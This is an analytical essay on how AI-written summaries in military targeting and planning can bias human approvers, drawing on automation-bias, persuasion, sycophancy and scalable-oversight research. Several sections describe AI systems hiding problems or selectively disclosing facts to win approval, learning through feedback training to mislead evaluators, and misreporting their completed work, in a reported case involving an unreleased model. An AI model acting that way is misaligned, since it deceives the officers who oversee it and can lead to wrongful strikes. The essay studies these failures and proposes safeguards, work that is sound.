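*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, then in most conditions received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest in people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

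The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong aircraft, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate among officers. If the same pattern holds in the armed forces, a short introduction to chatbots could make an officer's judgement worse before further training improves it. Many GenAI.mil users may now be at that stage.

As software improves, its remaining errors could become harder to catch, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The best software in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment produced about three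 bad options in a hundred. Reviewing a plan is a different task, and an officer has stronger reasons to be careful, but long runs of good plans could similarly make officers less attentive.

### Explanations raise acceptance of good and bad advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when software is wrong. More than 1,500 crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They were advised by an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some workers saw only the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a written reason.

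People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve results further, but they made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

An average score can hide this harm. Suppose software proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are good, and an official accepts 80 per cent of the good plans and 80 per cent of the bad ones. She makes 68 correct decisions, accepting 64 good plans and rejecting four bad ones. If explanations raise both acceptance rates to 90 per cent, she makes 74 correct decisions and appears to have improved, but she now rejects only two of the 20 bad plans. If approving a bad plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one, the explanations have made her decisions worse overall. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than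 the people it advised. In that situation, people can raise their score just by agreeing with the AI more often.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to judge 20 news headlines each. An AI system labelled the headlines true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. They were less persuasive when their logic was invalid.

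A writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts can choose whatever reason the reader will find most convincing, which may explain part of the difference. A reader can also spot invalid logic without outside information, but not a false premise. "The bridge is down, so the convoy must take the coast road" is valid reasoning even if the bridge is standing. Most participants had no special knowledge of the headlines' subjects, so an officer who knows the area may do better. But many items in a plan of 4,000 tasks will be outside the approver's expertise.

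### Persuasion by language models

Research on political persuasion suggests how far a model could sway its readers if it tried. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

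In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint of June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These systems were trying to persuade, usually in a conversation, and their audience had no duty to check anything. A planning tool instructed to describe a plan neutrally is in a different position. But the COA-GPT prototype was instructed to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, which is closer to a request for persuasion. Military briefings also normally contain dense detail. An approver who takes precise times and coordinates as a sign of careful work may be responding to the same feature that made the political messages effective, and may be able to check only a few of the details.

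### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and often decide to accept it as it is, rather than being helplessly biased towards machines.

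Across five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI told people which exit a maze led to. In some conditions it also drew the path as an explanation, so participants could check whether the line crossed a wall. On hard mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the exit. The path made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve without help. Explanations helped less when they took a lot of work to check. How often people accepted wrong answers also depended on how much money they could earn by being right.

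A simplified version of this reasoning shows why the results of different experiments need not conflict. Checking is worth the effort if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the check. A drawn path lowers c and raises d, so more people check. A fluent paragraph of reasons does neither. It may even lower the reader's estimate of q while the true chance of error stays the same, in which case fewer people check.

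For the Chinese ship, the possible loss L was an armed clash with China, so even a small probability q justified a demanding check. For one routine strike among 400, the expected loss may look too small to justify one, but it adds up over the whole operation. An official who decides strike by strike whether to check could therefore act reasonably each time and still leave a large total risk unchecked.

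*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the mixed results on explanations and argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only as far as it lets her verify the advice. Being easy to understand or describing how the software reasons is not enough. Highlighted words in a beer review, for example, show why the software called it positive, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is. The paper also argues that advice is hard to verify for most decisions, whatever the explanation looks like, as when a judge must consider whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

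A military plan contains some claims that an officer can easily check and others that are harder to verify. An officer who reads "The convoy leaves at 06:00 and its fuel arrives at 12:00" can verify the fault at once, especially if each time links to its entry in the plan. A longer rationale won't make "The opponent is unlikely to escalate" as easy to check. In the case of the ship, a link from the words about nuclear components to the manifest line that supposedly supported them might have exposed the error before anyone launched an aircraft.

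An officer who follows a link sees only what the database contains, whereas a participant could see every wall of the maze. The database used for Minab was out of date. A link also can't lead her to a hospital that the summary doesn't mention. Fok and Weld's argument concerns single decisions. An explanation that doesn't help an officer verify a particular plan could still teach her, over many exercises, what kind of mistake the software makes.

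Designers can also try to make people put more effort into checking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that, for example, required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. With 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A commander could ask officers to write down which targets and routes worry them before they open the summary. But if armed forces choose software by asking users what they like, such steps may be the first to be removed.

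### Twenty seconds per target

All these methods take time, and the best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

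The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch women listed by mistake, but not men whom the system had confused with militants.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A 20-second final look could be adequate after an analyst had spent hours on the file, but if the officers are right, it was sometimes nearly all the human scrutiny a target received. No outside body appears to have examined the system and published its findings.

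US targeting figures show how little time a large volume of targets can leave for reviewing each one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them all without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. The paper also cites a book on Maven, according to which the programme has reached 5,000 targets in a day. At that volume, one person working around the clock would have 17 seconds per target, and twenty officers working twelve hours each would have just under three minutes. Public accounts don't give the number of reviewers or the time they took.

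More officers would help, but they need the right skills. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

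Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to models that produce articulate recommendations with exact coordinates and ranked targets. They also warn that operators may learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. Working around the model protects operators no better than accepting everything if they end up rejecting good advice at random.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in military targeting. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval button records that somebody pressed it and when, but not what that person understood.

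Even an officer who regularly rejects plans may not be reviewing them carefully. Suppose software proposes 1,000 plans and 30 are bad. An attentive officer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects ten good ones, for a total of 25 rejections. Another officer, knowing that her superiors distrust anyone who approves everything, rejects 25 plans at random. On average, she catches fewer than one bad plan. The log shows the same number of approvals for both officers, so a supervisor would need to know which plans were bad to tell them apart, for instance by mixing plans with known faults in with the real ones. Airport security services use a similar method when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see.

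### Whether human staff would do better

Defenders of these systems can point out that human staff have misled commanders too. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never took place. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later studied the agency's intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He concluded that officials in Washington had received only the signals intelligence that supported the claim of an attack, although most of the intelligence contradicted it. Within days, Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam. The human summarisers' omissions had far more serious consequences than the false report on the Chinese ship.

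Human staff can also misreport what a machine has recorded correctly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing.

Having people on hand to answer questions does not always help. On 22 December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at them, according to Task & Purpose. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and another nearly hit the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's first sign of serious trouble came when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had taken for a missile.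 Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

These cases show that a human staff isn't safe, but they don't show that software is as good or better. They are famous because they went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the briefings in which a staff officer spoke up and prevented a mistake. The crews of both cruisers also worked from computer displays, so their errors were partly errors in using machines.

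A model that tends to leave out uncertainty may also do so on the same day in every headquarters that uses it, whereas a careless officer misleads only one. But engineers can correct a known fault in a model everywhere at once, which is impossible with people.

An experiment could compare summaries written by human staff with summaries written by software. Researchers would ask experienced officers to approve or reject a set of plans, some sound and some with serious faults that a separate team had planted. One group would read the staff summaries, another would read the software summaries, and a third would read the software summaries and be able to question a staff officer who had read the plans. Every group would have the same time to decide, and where possible officers would not know whether staff or software had written the summaries. The researchers would count both the faulty plans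 each group approved and the sound plans it rejected, because a group could avoid approving faulty plans by rejecting everything.

The experiment need not be very large. If officers catch 60 per cent of faulty plans with one kind of summary and 70 per cent with the other, researchers would need about 350 judgements of faulty plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-five officers in each group could provide these by judging ten faulty plans each, though in practice researchers would need more because judgements by the same officer tend to be similar. The Air Force already brought crews, software and scenarios together for the DASH experiments, but it compared the quality of plans, not approvals.

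A further group, in which software alone accepted or rejected the plans, would show whether the official adds anything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. This result is a reason to include the software-only group, but it does not predict how that group would score, because few of the experiments resembled military planning.

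The choice of faults would strongly affect the result. Software would probably do well if the team planted only wrong times and coordinates, and the human staff would probably do well if it planted only errors that a local officer would recognize. A fair test would use faults found in investigations of real operations, including some that can't be detected from the plan or the summary, such as an outdated database entry.

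## When the writer of the summary gains from approval

Most experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice treat the text as fixed. But developers keep adjusting that text, and they may adjust it according to how readers respond. They can train or select summarizing software to give the approver correct beliefs about a plan, or to get her to approve it. A clear summary does both when the plan is good. But if the plan is bad because it would strike a fuel depot beside a field hospital, a summary that mentions the hospital gives her a correct belief and loses her approval.

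Software has no career to advance. It "gains" from approval only in the sense that training or selection favours the versions whose plans pass.

### How approval becomes the target

Summaries can come to favor approval without anyone intending it. A developer might ask officers to rate each summary and then train the next version on the ratings. An officer who approved a plan in four minutes from a confident summary will probably rate it higher than one that listed three doubts and took her all afternoon. Her ratings are sincere, but she can't lower them because a summary left out a hospital she has never heard of.

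Procurement can have the same effect without any training. An armed force comparing two tools may count how many plans commanders approve at first reading, because the figure is easy to collect and looks like a measure of good planning. It would then choose a tool that leaves out the hospital over one that reports it. A vendor may also rewrite the software's instructions whenever customers complain that its summaries are alarming.

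The incentive to leave out problems is stronger if one system writes both the plan and the summary, and its developer rewards it when the plan is approved. Suppose the plan has a convoy leaving before its fuel arrives. The system can raise the chance of approval by rescheduling the convoy or by omitting the problem from the summary. Rescheduling may disrupt fifty other tasks, while the omission changes one line. If the reward depends only on approval, the system earns the same reward for an approved plan whether it fixed the problem or hid it.

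A slight tendency to omit things can become a strong one if the software writes many drafts and picks the one most likely to be approved. Suppose a model leaves the hospital out of 20 per cent of its drafts, and a program that predicts approval always scores those drafts higher. If the software writes ten drafts and shows the approver the highest-scoring one, she gets a summary without the hospital 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

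### Training on ratings and sycophancy

Researchers have mostly studied this problem as sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already seems to believe. Developers usually train commercial language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

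Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes sycophancy worse. In an idealized version of it, each possible answer gets a new probability:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If drafts that omit the hospital score one point and the others score none, their share rises from 20 per cent to 40 per cent when β is 1, and to 65 per cent when β is 2. If both kinds score the same, the share stays at 20 per cent. If the model never omits the hospital before training, the share stays at zero.

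Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

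Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people like answers that match their beliefs. A commander is in this position if she tells the software that she favours a river crossing and then rates its page on the crossing. Other officers who have read the plan would be better raters.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a false belief. In the hospital example, a penalty of one point for each draft that omits the hospital would cancel the effect exactly. They prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that works, but they have not tried it in practice. It also requires a program that can detect when a draft omits something important, which is possible only if somebody has specified what is important.

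Sycophancy has also appeared in commercial products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model "Are you sure?" changed its answer in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although the question contains no new information.

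Commanders routinely ask their staff whether they are sure. If a commander asks this of software that has estimated 40 civilian casualties, and the figure drops to 25, she can't tell whether the software has corrected a mistake or deferred to her. She would learn more by asking which table and database entry the 40 came from.

### Sixty approvals from thirty good plans

Knowing that a summary favours approval, and discounting it accordingly, may not be enough to protect an approver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly to a judge, who knows how he designed it.

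The same figures work for plans. Of every 100 plans, 30 meet the approver's standard. She can't tell which, and she consents to a plan if she is at least 50 per cent confident that it is good. With no further information she rejects everything, because her confidence in each plan is only 30 per cent. If the page always revealed whether the plan was good, she would approve 30. The policy that gets the most plans approved is to recommend every good plan and three sevenths of the bad ones:

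| | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Bad plans (70) | 30 | 40 |

When she sees a recommendation, the plan has a 30 in 60 chance of being good, which just meets her threshold. She therefore approves all 60 recommended plans, half of them bad, although she knows the policy and reasons correctly. If the software recommended one more bad plan, her confidence would fall below 50 per cent and she would approve none.

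Under this policy, the page doesn't help her make more correct decisions. She makes 70 (30 approvals and 40 rejections), the same number she would have made by rejecting all the plans unread.

A stricter approver leaves less room for this. The largest possible number of approvals is the number of good plans divided by the confidence she requires, so if she insists on 90 per cent, the software can get only 33 plans approved, about three of them bad. Even someone who would otherwise accept even odds would benefit from this stricter standard, because once the developer had adjusted the software to it, she would make about 97 correct decisions instead of 70.

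In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable. An approver who knew this and required 50 per cent confidence that a plan was viable would approve any of them without further information. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains nothing from persuasion when the receiver already takes the action the sender prefers. Software tuned for approval would then do best with a summary that gave no information about which three plans in a hundred were not viable.

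None of this requires a false statement. For example, a page could report whether any target lies within 100 metres of a protected site. All 30 good plans would pass this check, but so would 30 of the bad ones, including the plan to bomb the depot 150 metres from the hospital. The answer is true on every page, and anyone can verify it. A designer who chose the limit by seeing which one got the most plans approved could arrive at the policy in the table without knowing about Bayesian persuasion.

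### What the approver has to know

The result assumes that the sender commits to a policy in advance, that the receiver knows the policy, and that the sender can't hide or distort the outcome afterwards. Without that commitment, the software could also recommend the remaining 40 bad plans. An approver who expected this would learn nothing from a recommendation and would reject all 100 plans.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real cases where the assumption is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a leading journal to consider it.

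Planning software satisfies part of the assumption better than a staff officer does. A fixed version applies the same instructions and learned weights to every plan, so testers can run it on plans with known faults and measure how many bad ones it recommends. But the measurement no longer applies once the vendor updates the model, and the approver will seldom have seen it. If she believes that the software recommends only good plans when it actually recommends every plan, she will approve all 100, including 70 bad ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than their model does, but their proof assumes that the receiver understands how the sender behaves, so 60 is not an upper limit for an approver who lacks that understanding.

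### When silence counts as bad news

An older theory is more encouraging. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when he has withheld something. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

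Suppose a plan has between zero and four strikes near protected sites, each number is equally likely, and the software knows the number. If the summary omits it, the approver expects two on average. Plans with zero or one would look better with the number printed, so software tuned for approval prints it for them. A missing number then means two, three or four strikes, with an average of three, so printing the number also helps plans with two. The same reasoning then applies to plans with three. In the end, the number is missing only for plans with four, and the approver can infer this from the omission.

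This unravelling, as economists call it, fails if the software can print a false number that nobody checks. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes earlier results showing that disclosure also stays incomplete if it has a cost, or if the reader isn't sure that the sender has the information. In the second case, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes, a sender with no evidence can't prove that he has none. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) points out that the classical result doesn't hold when information is only partly verifiable.

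An ordinary one-page summary has three weaknesses. Every fact included leaves less room for others. If the summary doesn't mention protected sites, there may be none nearby, the software may not have checked for them, or the page may have been full. And nobody can verify a rating such as "risk of escalation: low" in advance.

Compulsory fields that ordinary code fills in from the underlying records bring the page closer to Milgrom's conditions. They could include the number of strikes near protected sites, the date of the oldest image used for any target, and the number of targets that nobody has checked against a second source. An approver is more likely to notice a blank field than a missing sentence. A compulsory date might have prompted a question in the case of the school in Minab, where the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

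Even when facts can be verified, the writer may withhold some if the approver can only say yes or no. Milgrom's buyer could buy any quantity, so each favourable fact increased the sale a little. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, studied readers who have only a few options. In a version of one of their examples, plans have a quality between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the approver consents if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. With full disclosure, she approves a quarter of the plans. But if the writer reports only "at least 0.5" for every plan above that mark, the average quality of those plans is 0.75, and she approves half of all plans. The writer has no reason to give exact figures, because a plan at 0.9 passes anyway and a plan at 0.6 would be rejected.

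The same game can also end in full disclosure, which happens if the approver reads "at least 0.5" as "0.5" and the developer knows that she does. An armed force could make this a rule by requiring approvers to treat any range as its worst value. It could also let the approver accept only part of a plan, such as 393 of the 400 strikes, which would make her choice more like the buyer's choice of quantity.

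### Training on the judgement of hurried readers

The theory shows what software tuned for approval could do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether ordinary training produces such behavior, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training.

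In the first task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of such work had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks have known right answers, and the evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

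Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward imitated the evaluators' habit of writing a few easy tests. The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
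|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

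These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models were never given the passage. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

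Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with chatbot users' preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model showed no sign of exploiting the reward. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, it learned little but still did not exploit the reward, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault, and nobody appears to have repeated that part with the fault corrected.

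So the experiment is weak evidence about the normal training of commercial models. But the fault that Chandna and colleagues found resembles the approver's situation, because a reward model given an argument without the passage is like an official given a page without the plan. If a developer trained summarizing software on that official's ratings, the ratings could reward plausible summaries whether or not they were faithful. The analogy is imperfect, because the software would normally have the whole plan and so could learn to be right. The improvement after the repair suggests the inexpensive precaution of collecting ratings only from people who have the plan in front of them and enough time to read the part they are rating.

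Chandna and colleagues do think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They distinguish users from paid annotators, who can follow instructions about what to reward. Officers who rate the summaries they work from are users in this sense. Models deliberately set up to persuade can go much further, as the experiments on political persuasion showed.

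### False reports about completed work

Planning software increasingly carries out tasks as well as writing text, and then reports what it did. Suppose the summary reads "All 400 targets checked against current imagery", but the software stopped after checking 380. The approver can't test that claim against the plan because it describes the software's own work, and all 400 targets may still be sound.

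This kind of fault contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company said on 28 September that the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai wrote that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests had not accurately disclosed its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorization and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

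Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks more capably and was less prone to stop before finishing, but described its work less reliably. This may be because training that rewards finishing a task also rewards claiming to have finished it, whenever the grader can't tell the two apart. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and said it would look for the cause. None of the press accounts gives the rate of false reports or the wording of the tests, so it isn't possible to say how often a planning tool built on such a model would misstate its work.

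OpenAI also plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That will help only as far as the graders can recognize a false report. If they can't, the training may favour reports that are harder to fault but no more accurate, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Graders and approvers can check many claims of this kind against a record that the model doesn't write. If the software must fetch each image from a server, the server's log shows whether it fetched 400 or 380, and ordinary code can print that number beside the claim. The log does not show whether the software examined the images properly.

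### Whether known failures fit this explanation

A sceptic can reply that the military failures on record, such as the false report on the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab, look like plain mistakes. Public accounts of the two cases don't suggest that anyone had trained software to win approval. There appears to be no public evidence that any armed force or contractor has trained a planning system on commanders' approvals. The results on sycophancy also come from civilian questions.

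The reply is right about those two cases, and it is a good reason not to describe current planning tools as salesmen, but it is less convincing as a general reassurance. Many of these tools use commercial language models, which their developers trained partly on human ratings. Even if the contractor never trains a model, procurement and customer complaints can favour tools that win approval. The prompt for the COA-GPT prototype asked for reasons in favour of the plan.

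A single omission can't show whether the software made a plain error or was tuned for approval, because it looks the same either way. The difference would appear only across many summaries. Plain errors should make plans look worse about as often as better, while software tuned for approval would mostly make them look better.

An armed force could test this with a random sample of summaries, including those of rejected plans. Accident reports are unsuitable because investigators mostly study plans that were approved and then went wrong, and errors in the summaries of those plans will tend to favour approval, whatever caused them. Suppose reviewers of the random sample find 40 errors that matter, and 30 of them favour the plan. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 30 or more of the 40 would favour the plan in about one such sample in 900.

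Such a result would not establish the cause. Models also tend to drop uncertainty and broaden conclusions when they summarize civilian texts, which could make a plan look better even if the model was never rewarded for approval. To separate the two causes, the reviewers could give the same plans to versions of the software from before and after the developer trained it on officers' ratings, or from before and after a round of customer complaints. If the later version's summaries are more favorable to the plans, the ratings or complaints are the likely cause. This requires a contract that obliges the vendor to keep the old versions.

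## Checking the summary with the help of other AI systems

An approver can't read 4,000 tasks before a deadline, but other AI systems can. She could have them search the plan for anything decisive that the summary leaves out, and then judge their findings herself. These may also be wrong or incomplete, so this helps only if checking a finding takes much less time and skill than making it.

### Scalable oversight

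Researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people judge work too large or too hard to check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest method, which was to let people discuss difficult questions with an unreliable language model. People with this help did substantially better than the model did alone and better than they did without it. Other methods give the AI systems more specific tasks, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, debate and prover-verifier games among them.

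Most of this research aims to improve training, for which developers want accurate judgements of a model's answers so that they can reward the right ones. An approver only has to decide on one plan, so some experiments fit her case better than they fit the researchers' own purpose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) listed as a limitation that they had tested debate only with already trained models. An approver would use such models too. Some newer work also concerns systems already in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol, with formal guarantees, for overseeing AI agents that act step by step.

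The approver is a "weaker" judge in the limited sense that she hasn't read the plan, though she may understand war much better than the software does. Results so far are most encouraging when the judge lacks information, as she does here, and less so when she lacks skill.

### Staged summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Human raters compared each summary only with the passage or earlier summaries it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting ratings from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

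The intermediate summaries also let a reader work down from the final page to the source. Software could divide the invented plan's 4,000 tasks into 80 groups of 50, and the groups into eight sections of ten. An officer checking the page first compares it with the eight section summaries. She then picks one section and compares its summary with the ten group summaries below it, picks one group, and reads its 50 tasks. If each summary has 250 words and each task 40, these 68 items total 6,500 words, or about 80 minutes' work at 80 words a minute (one task every 30 seconds).

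How much a single path reveals depends on where the model dropped the missing item:

| Where the model dropped the item | Chance that one randomly chosen path passes the gap |
|---|---|
| Between the section summaries and the page | Certain |
| Between the group summaries and a section summary | 1 in 8 |
| Between the tasks and a group summary | 1 in 80 |

Eight officers could check the entire middle level. Each would compare one section summary with its ten group summaries, which takes about 35 minutes. Only the lowest level would then remain unchecked, and random samples and fields computed by ordinary code can cover part of it.

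But even officers who followed all 80 paths could miss the convoy that leaves before its fuel arrives, because its departure and its fuel delivery are in different groups. Each group summary may fairly represent its 50 tasks, and each section summary its groups, but every comparison follows a single branch, so no comparison includes both the departure and the delivery.

Wu and colleagues saw the same weakness in summaries of novels. An early detail may turn out to matter only at the end, and a theme may consist of hints too slight to appear in any chapter summary. GPT-3, given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, mistook a request for a character's hand in a dance for a marriage proposal. Errors also accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries, and readers rated the final summaries well below the individual steps. GPT-3 is obsolete, but even a better model can't compare two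 entries if the software never shows it both together.

It would help if the software also summarized the tasks grouped by place, so that the depot appeared next to the hospital and the convoy next to its fuel. Wu and colleagues found that moving only the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries significantly. If a fact appears in one version of the summary but not in another, an officer can ask why.

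### A second model as critic

In critique, a second model checks the summary against the plan and lists errors and omissions. One item might read, "Task 2,311 strikes a fuel depot. The annex on protected sites lists a field hospital 150 metres away. The summary does not mention the hospital." The model has to search the whole plan to find this omission, but an officer can confirm it by looking up the task and the annex entry.

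In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote deliberately misleading summaries of texts and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Other people working alone found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time. Those who also saw eight critiques written by a model found it 45 per cent of the time, without taking appreciably longer. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, which is the hardest fault for an approver to see. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws, in texts of at most a few thousand words.

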